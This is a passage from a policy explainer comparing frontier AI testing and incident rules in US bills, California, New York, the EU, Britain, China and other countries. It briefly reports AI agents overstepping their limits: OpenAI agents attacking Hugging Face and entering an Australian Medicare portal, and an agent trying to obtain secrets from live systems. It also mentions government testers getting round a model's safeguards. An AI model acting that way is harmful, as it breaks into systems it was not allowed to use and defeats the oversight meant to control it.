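Developers below the top tier face a lighter check. Those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year. The auditor checks whether the company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. A start-up that spent $5 billion on a powerful model before selling anything would face neither check, though it would still have to publish a report when it released the model.

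The developer pays its assessor, which creates a conflict of interest. The bill tries to limit this with rules on independence and a yearly government study of the assessment market. The department would also have to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the assessor had warned of the problem. But the bill shields assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so a bank that lost money because an assessor was careless could not recover it from the assessor.

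Obernolte and Trahan made their July bill, the FRONTIER Act, stricter on hacking than the June draft. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk covered cyberattacks that a model carried out without meaningful human oversight. The bill also covers help with building a "cyber weapon", so it applies when a model assists a human hacker. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in the draft.

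A model could still threaten the financial system without clearly meeting the bill's definition of a catastrophe. Stealing $1 billion from banks would probably count as a loss of property. An attack that stopped a large bank from making payments for a day might not count, even if it left other banks short of $100 billion, because most of the money would be delayed rather than lost. The bill also explicitly excludes falls in share value.

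The Commerce Secretary could stop a model that presents an "imminent" catastrophic risk. In the most urgent cases, a provisional order could take effect without warning and last up to 45 days. The developer could ask the department for a hearing within ten days, but could not go to court until the Secretary issued a final order, except to bring constitutional claims. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Each order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would get a copy within three days.

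These orders would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would give developers more protection than Anthropic had in June. But it might not prevent a repeat, because officials could argue that use by foreign military intelligence services, one of the grounds in the June letter, is a different kind of risk.

### One model under two bills

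Suppose one of the largest developers finishes a model on 1 March and wants to release it the same day. The model can break into well-protected company networks, and its safeguards stop most criminals but not the most persistent.

Under the American AI Security Act, the developer gives the NSA access to the model and waits for its review. By 31 March the NSA has found a way round the safeguards, and it extends the review to 30 April. It recommends that only customers who have proved their identity be allowed to use the model to write exploits. The developer makes the change and releases the model in May. If the NSA had found nothing by 30 April because its testers were busy with other models, the developer could have released the original version.

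Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer publishes its own risk assessment and releases the model on 1 March. Its assessor last reported in January, so the next regular report may not come until July. If the assessor decides the new hacking ability invalidates its earlier conclusions, it must report this within seven days. If it sees an imminent catastrophe, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who may suspend the model. But a weakness that helps a few skilled criminals may not qualify as one, so the model could stay on the market while the developer works on a fix.

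The first bill catches the weakness before criminals can use it, but delays the model by two months for every customer, including banks that want it for defence. The second avoids the delay but relies on somebody noticing the problem in time.

The outcome reverses if the developer keeps the model for its own research. The American AI Security Act would require a review only before deployment, so the NSA might never see the model. The FRONTIER Act would require the assessor to consider the risks of internal use, and the Secretary could order the company to stop using the model.

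### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let a federal judge halt a model posing an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The FRONTIER Act has almost the same thresholds but would leave the decision to the Commerce Secretary.

Critics consider Anthropic's draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would require officials to persuade a judge before stopping a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets them stop it first and defend the decision later. American judges can issue emergency orders within hours, so the extra step need not be slow. Lack of evidence is the greater problem, because officials who have not tested the model themselves may have little to show a judge except the developer's own results.

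Anthropic has an interest in this arrangement, since a requirement to go to a judge first would make sudden restrictions like those of June much harder to impose. The safeguard could still be a good one, because smaller developers would be even less able to survive a mistaken order. But Anthropic might be the target of such orders, so it is poorly placed to decide how difficult they should be to obtain.

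### What California and New York already require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what level of danger they consider too high, and how they use outside evaluators.

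When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and disclose how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation.

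Under SB 53, the developer chooses the tests and decides whether the results are good enough. The law does not require the developer to hire an outside evaluator or allow the state to block a release. A developer could honestly report a worrying result and release the model the same day. The report would still be useful to customers and to a court deciding whether the developer had been careful.

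New York has also enacted a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act (Sokler, Hecht and colleagues, 2026, *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*). Its amended version closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents, and fines can reach $3 million for repeated violations. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, will oversee the law. That could help the state identify which banks a dangerous model might affect, but the office will not test models before release.

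Other states may follow. In May, Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a bill on transparency and accountability for the largest models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### The fight over state law

Congress can override state laws, which is called pre-emption. Developers generally prefer one national rule to a different one in each state. Opponents of pre-emption fear that Congress will replace state laws with something weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups made this argument to the Senate in September. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits as a minimum that states could add to.

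For three years, the June draft would have overridden state laws on developing models while preserving those on how people use AI, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that civil society, AI safety and labour groups criticised even this temporary override.

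The FRONTIER Act's override of state law covers fewer subjects but has no end date. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports or the disclosure of catastrophic risks. They could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and apply general laws that do not target AI developers. A state attorney general could also choose to receive developers' reports and sue any developer that broke the federal rules.

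The clause would stop states from introducing their own compulsory tests, because it covers any requirement to give outsiders access to a model to assess catastrophic risk. Its effect on existing laws is less certain. California could argue that the duties it already imposes are not "new", while a developer could reply that any duty beyond the federal ones counts as new.

Many of the FRONTIER Act's disclosure rules resemble the states', and the act adds outside assessors and emergency orders that California and New York lack, so it would not simply replace strong state rules with weak federal ones. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft's safety framework requirements also closely tracked state law.

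The timing is a bigger problem, because the bill would give large developers a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks but does not delay the override. If a court read the clause broadly, California could lose the power to enforce its framework rules months before the federal ones began. The largest developers would have even longer to hire an assessor, because their deadline would fall a year after the Commerce Department licensed the first one able to do the work. Congress could close this gap by delaying the override until the federal duties take effect.

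### Why the Senate talks stalled

Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar spent September negotiating another bill. It would have required developers to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm. The Commerce Secretary could have demanded proof and sent government auditors to test the developers' products, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The government could also have blocked some unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court.

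Stan reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) that the main dispute was over who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. The negotiators had also not agreed on how much power the government should have over releases. Their draft would have overridden some state laws, a step many supporters of stricter rules oppose.

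A compromise was also less attractive for two other reasons. President Trump said on 14 September that existing laws were adequate, so Republicans had reason to doubt that he would sign a bill. Warner, whose support would have helped with Democrats, thought the draft focused too much on reporting incidents after they happened. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back," he told Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*.

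The talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). He blocked Warner's bill the same day.

Some Democrats and their allies have since proposed going further than the negotiators. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published a plan in October for government and independent experts to test models continuously, with audits before release (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). The strictest proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September. It would ban superintelligence, pause the development of the most advanced systems until new rules existed, and then require federal approval before deployment. Some violations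 could bring 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

In early December, the main proposals had got this far:

| Proposal | Latest known step |
|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Sent to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Published as a discussion draft in June 2026 |
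| Warner's July bill | Introduced on 21 July |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House in July |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's draft | Talks stalled in late September |
| Warner's Safety Board bill | Blocked by Cruz on 29 September |
| American AI Security Act | Sent to two House committees in November |

Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Gottheimer was already discussing priorities for the next Congress a week after he introduced his bill.

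## What do the European Union, Britain, China and others require?

European Union law already requires developers of the most powerful AI models to test them. Britain relies on agreements with developers. China requires tests before a chatbot opens to the public, but these mostly check whether its answers are politically and socially acceptable.

### The European duty to test

The European duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations by multiplying a model's parameters by its training tokens, and then by six. By that estimate, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens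 would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the European threshold but below California's.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this model used 40 billion per token, the total would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴ and the presumption would not apply, even if the model were very good at hacking. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can still designate such a model because of what it can do. A developer whose model passes the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

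Article 55 gives these developers four duties:

1. Evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses.
2. Assess and reduce the systemic risks.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and the computers it runs on from attackers.

The Act's preamble adds that developers should evaluate a model before it first goes on the market. They can do this themselves or hire outsiders. No official has to approve the release, and the Act sets no pass mark. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the Act's other rules but not from these. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

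Because Article 55 is short, a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. Developers who follow its safety chapter assess four risks in particular: loss of human control, hacking, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer decides in advance how much of each risk is acceptable, runs its tests, and sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The developer may go ahead only if the risks meet the criteria it set. Independent evaluators should normally take part as well, but a developer can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one already examined, or if it looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

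*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. Elon Musk's X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it has to find another way to show that it does.

The code also gives developers two days to report that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. But the five-day deadline would not have brought the news sooner, because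 OpenAI went public a day after it discovered its role. It is also unclear whether the Act covers the research prototype mainly responsible for the attack, since most of the Act's duties depend on a developer putting a model on the European market.

### What the AI Office can do about a bad result

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself and order a developer to fix problems. In serious cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It normally uses these powers after a release, which is too late for an open-weight model.

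Developers that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $30 billion, the maximum would be $900 million. If that company thought its chance of the maximum fine was above about 22%, skipping the $200 million test in the earlier invented example would have a higher expected cost than running it. But the Commission may well impose much smaller fines, and it has not yet shown how it will treat a developer that tests badly rather than not at all.

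The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August. His date may be more reliable, since his firm represents AI companies in their dealings with the regulator. He also says that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

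The AI Office's questions about independent evaluations matter because the code's exceptions could let a developer avoid outside evaluators entirely. If a developer says it could not find a qualified evaluator, the office can ask where it looked. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself.

The office has few people to do this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the new powers began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office, and according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is its lead scientific adviser. The Commission also plans to help set up a European capacity for evaluating models in 2027, which must cover cybersecurity, according to Mondaq's *EU Commission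 Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan*. Until then, the office will often have to judge developers' tests from written descriptions.

Campaigners want it to act quickly anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wants regulators to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident. But most of these companies are American, and President Trump has threatened the EU over its fines on American technology firms. A large fine for poor testing could therefore lead to a trade dispute as well as a court case.

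The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the AI Omnibus, which delayed parts of the law. The rules for "high-risk" systems now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). High-risk systems include those that banks use to assess a person's creditworthiness. European banks therefore have longer to make their loan-scoring systems comply, but developers of frontier models already have to test for hacking.

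### Britain's access to American models

AISI's access to new models depends on the American government as well as on developers' goodwill. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that AISI would again be able to test the latest models before release. AISI was already testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan credited talks with the US government and developers, including a meeting that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit.

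AISI had probably missed at least one important model by then. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, AISI said in a letter published in September that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it. Narayan also told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks, but without a law he could not require them to comply.

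Making AISI's access compulsory would not fully solve this problem. Suppose British law required Anthropic to hand over a model before selling it in Britain, while American export controls barred Anthropic from sharing it with foreigners. The company could obey both governments only by keeping the model out of Britain. This is a stronger version of the objection from Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds, who fears that a testing law would make Britain lose access to frontier models. He told the BBC that proposing regulation with "no one to regulate" was as bad as having the companies but no rules, Nation.Cymru reports.

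Evidence on how often regulation keeps models away is limited. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites these figures to warn against more regulation. But Britain's figure was 7% without a testing law, and the EU's was only four percentage points higher with its whole rulebook, including its privacy and competition rules. Reynolds could answer that developers have less to lose by leaving Britain because it is a much smaller market than the EU, and that one missing frontier model could matter more than ten minor ones.

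### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain may still get some compulsory powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which began as an update to its cybersecurity rules. The bill covers essential services such as energy, water and health, and adds data centres and companies that run other firms' IT. Banks answer to their own regulators, but the bill would cover many of their suppliers.

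Organisations covered by the bill would have to notify their regulator of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. Data centres and IT suppliers would then have to tell the customers they had probably harmed, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the Australian agency about a month after recording the incident. A British data centre that waited that long would break the law, but the bill's ordinary reporting rules do not apply to an AI developer just because its agent broke into someone else's computers.

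On 19 October the government proposed an amendment on AI. A week earlier, Narayan had promised changes including "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses", according to Infosecurity Magazine. People who have read the clause disagree about how much it does. Smith argues that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and punish those that refused. If a power company used an American model, for example, the model's developer could count as one of its critical suppliers.

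Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the clause does too little. He says it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and objects that a company cannot lose oversight it never had. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of such an incident, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller also says companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. His company, HelmGuard, monitors AI agents and found one trying to obtain secrets from its live systems. Its defences stopped the agent, so there was no incident to report.

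Both readings could prove right, because the clause leaves much of the detail to later regulations. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government will consult industry on those regulations. Ministers could use broad powers narrowly, and a future government could use the same powers to require tests without a new act of Parliament.

Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, put forward three amendments on giving AISI legal powers, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Ministers have also explored powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously endanger national security, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026). Such a power would put Britain near the top of the ladder of obligation, even if testing stayed voluntary.

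The House of Commons considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and the bill is due back in the Lords on 7 December. Pressure for stricter rules has grown. Organisations reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said an attack that disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions was AI-enabled.

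### China tests the answers

China has the strictest control over the release of AI services of the countries discussed here. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators apply this requirement to most public chatbots, and in practice a company has to complete the filing before it launches the service.

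A technical standard from 2024, TC260-003, explains how to do the assessment. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, among them undermining the state, discrimination, stealing trade secrets and violating privacy. It then samples at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also tests refusals:

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
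|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

A model should answer some questions about China's political system and history, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse anything sensitive. The national standard that replaced this document in November 2025 takes the same general approach.

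These tests have pass marks, which the European law lacks, but they reveal little about the dangers that worry central banks. A chatbot could answer 15 of the 300 forbidden questions and still pass. Some of those questions may concern terrorism or weapons, but the standard does not measure whether a model can take over a computer network or help a novice in a laboratory. The focus on Chinese users may help explain why CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking more censored in Chinese than in English.

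The Measures do not apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public. Moonshot therefore has to file its chatbot in China, but the Measures do not clearly require it to test a model's hacking ability before publishing the weights for the rest of the world. A government-backed safety framework from September 2025 discusses cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but it is voluntary. The proposed ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure could lead to a testing requirement, since officials would need a way to find out which models have that ability.

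### Other countries

South Korea has a testing duty similar to Europe's. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of very large models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to send the results to the science ministry. The threshold is 10²⁶ calculations, as in California. The ministry can order a developer to correct a violation, but the maximum fine for ignoring the order is 30 million won, about $20,000. The developer in the invented example would save 10,000 times that amount by skipping its test. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

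In 2024 the Australian government consulted on ten compulsory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, one of which would have required developers to test models before deployment and monitor them afterwards. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws and a new AI safety institute instead. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal six months later. The guardrails might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was using the agent internally in another country.

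India briefly tried a stricter approach in March 2024, when its technology ministry told companies to get government permission before offering "under-tested" AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors objected, and the ministry dropped the requirement two weeks later. It had never explained how a company could show that a model had been tested enough.

Japan's AI law of 2025 lets the government investigate problems and advise companies, but has no penalties. Canada's proposed AI law would have required risk assessments for some systems, but lapsed in January 2025. In Singapore, model testing is mostly voluntary, though the financial regulator proposed guidelines in November 2025 on how banks should test and manage the AI they use.

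| | Who tests | Who sees the result | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The developer, normally with outside evaluators | The AI Office | Not through prior approval, but it can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Britain | AISI, if the developer agrees | AISI and the developer | No |
| China | The company offering the service | The internet regulator | Yes, for public services in China |
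| South Korea | The developer | The science ministry | Not through prior approval, but it can order corrections |

### Who tests a model made abroad?

Most countries import their frontier models, so their laws have to cover foreign companies. The EU applies its rules to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based, and requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in the EU. This works well when the developer has European customers and revenue to lose.

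Open-weight models are harder to regulate. Suppose a Chinese company publishes a powerful model and clearly forbids its use in the EU, but a Spanish software firm downloads it anyway and builds it into a product for local banks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the Spanish firm then counts as the model's provider and must meet a provider's duties. If the model poses systemic risk, a firm with perhaps 50 employees would have to test it for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. The rule closes a loophole, but the firm would probably lack the experts and training records needed for these tests.

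Governments could save effort by sharing tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count AISI-like bodies in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and several of these institutes have run joint exercises to compare methods. The British and American institutes also assessed an important model, Kimi K3, together and published quickly. But no agreement requires one government to accept another's results. American and European medicines regulators, by comparison, accept many of each other's factory inspections, so they don't have to send two teams to the same factory.

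Five governments that each needed 30 days to test a model would delay its developer by a month if they worked at the same time, but by five months if they worked one after another. The White House's request in September that American agencies go first was a step towards testing in turn.

Sharing results is harder than sharing methods. A report on how to get round a model's safeguards is useful to defenders in every country, but each extra copy gives spies another chance to steal it. Governments may also test for different things. The Bank of England would learn almost nothing about hacking from a Chinese filing, and an American test of a model without safeguards would not show how the European version responds to a criminal.

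Bailey, who chairs the FSB, has asked the G20 countries to support the safe release of frontier models and wants more cooperation on testing them. Burnham plans to take this further when Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, with an agreement called the Manchester Compact. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, it would commit governments to four aims:

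- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham has also offered other countries AISI's expertise, which could help those that have no testers of their own. The plan does not yet specify who the independent experts would be or what would happen to a developer that turned them away. The G20 cannot pass laws and works by consensus, so the compact would need American and Chinese support. But Trump has rejected technology executives' calls for coordinated global regulation.
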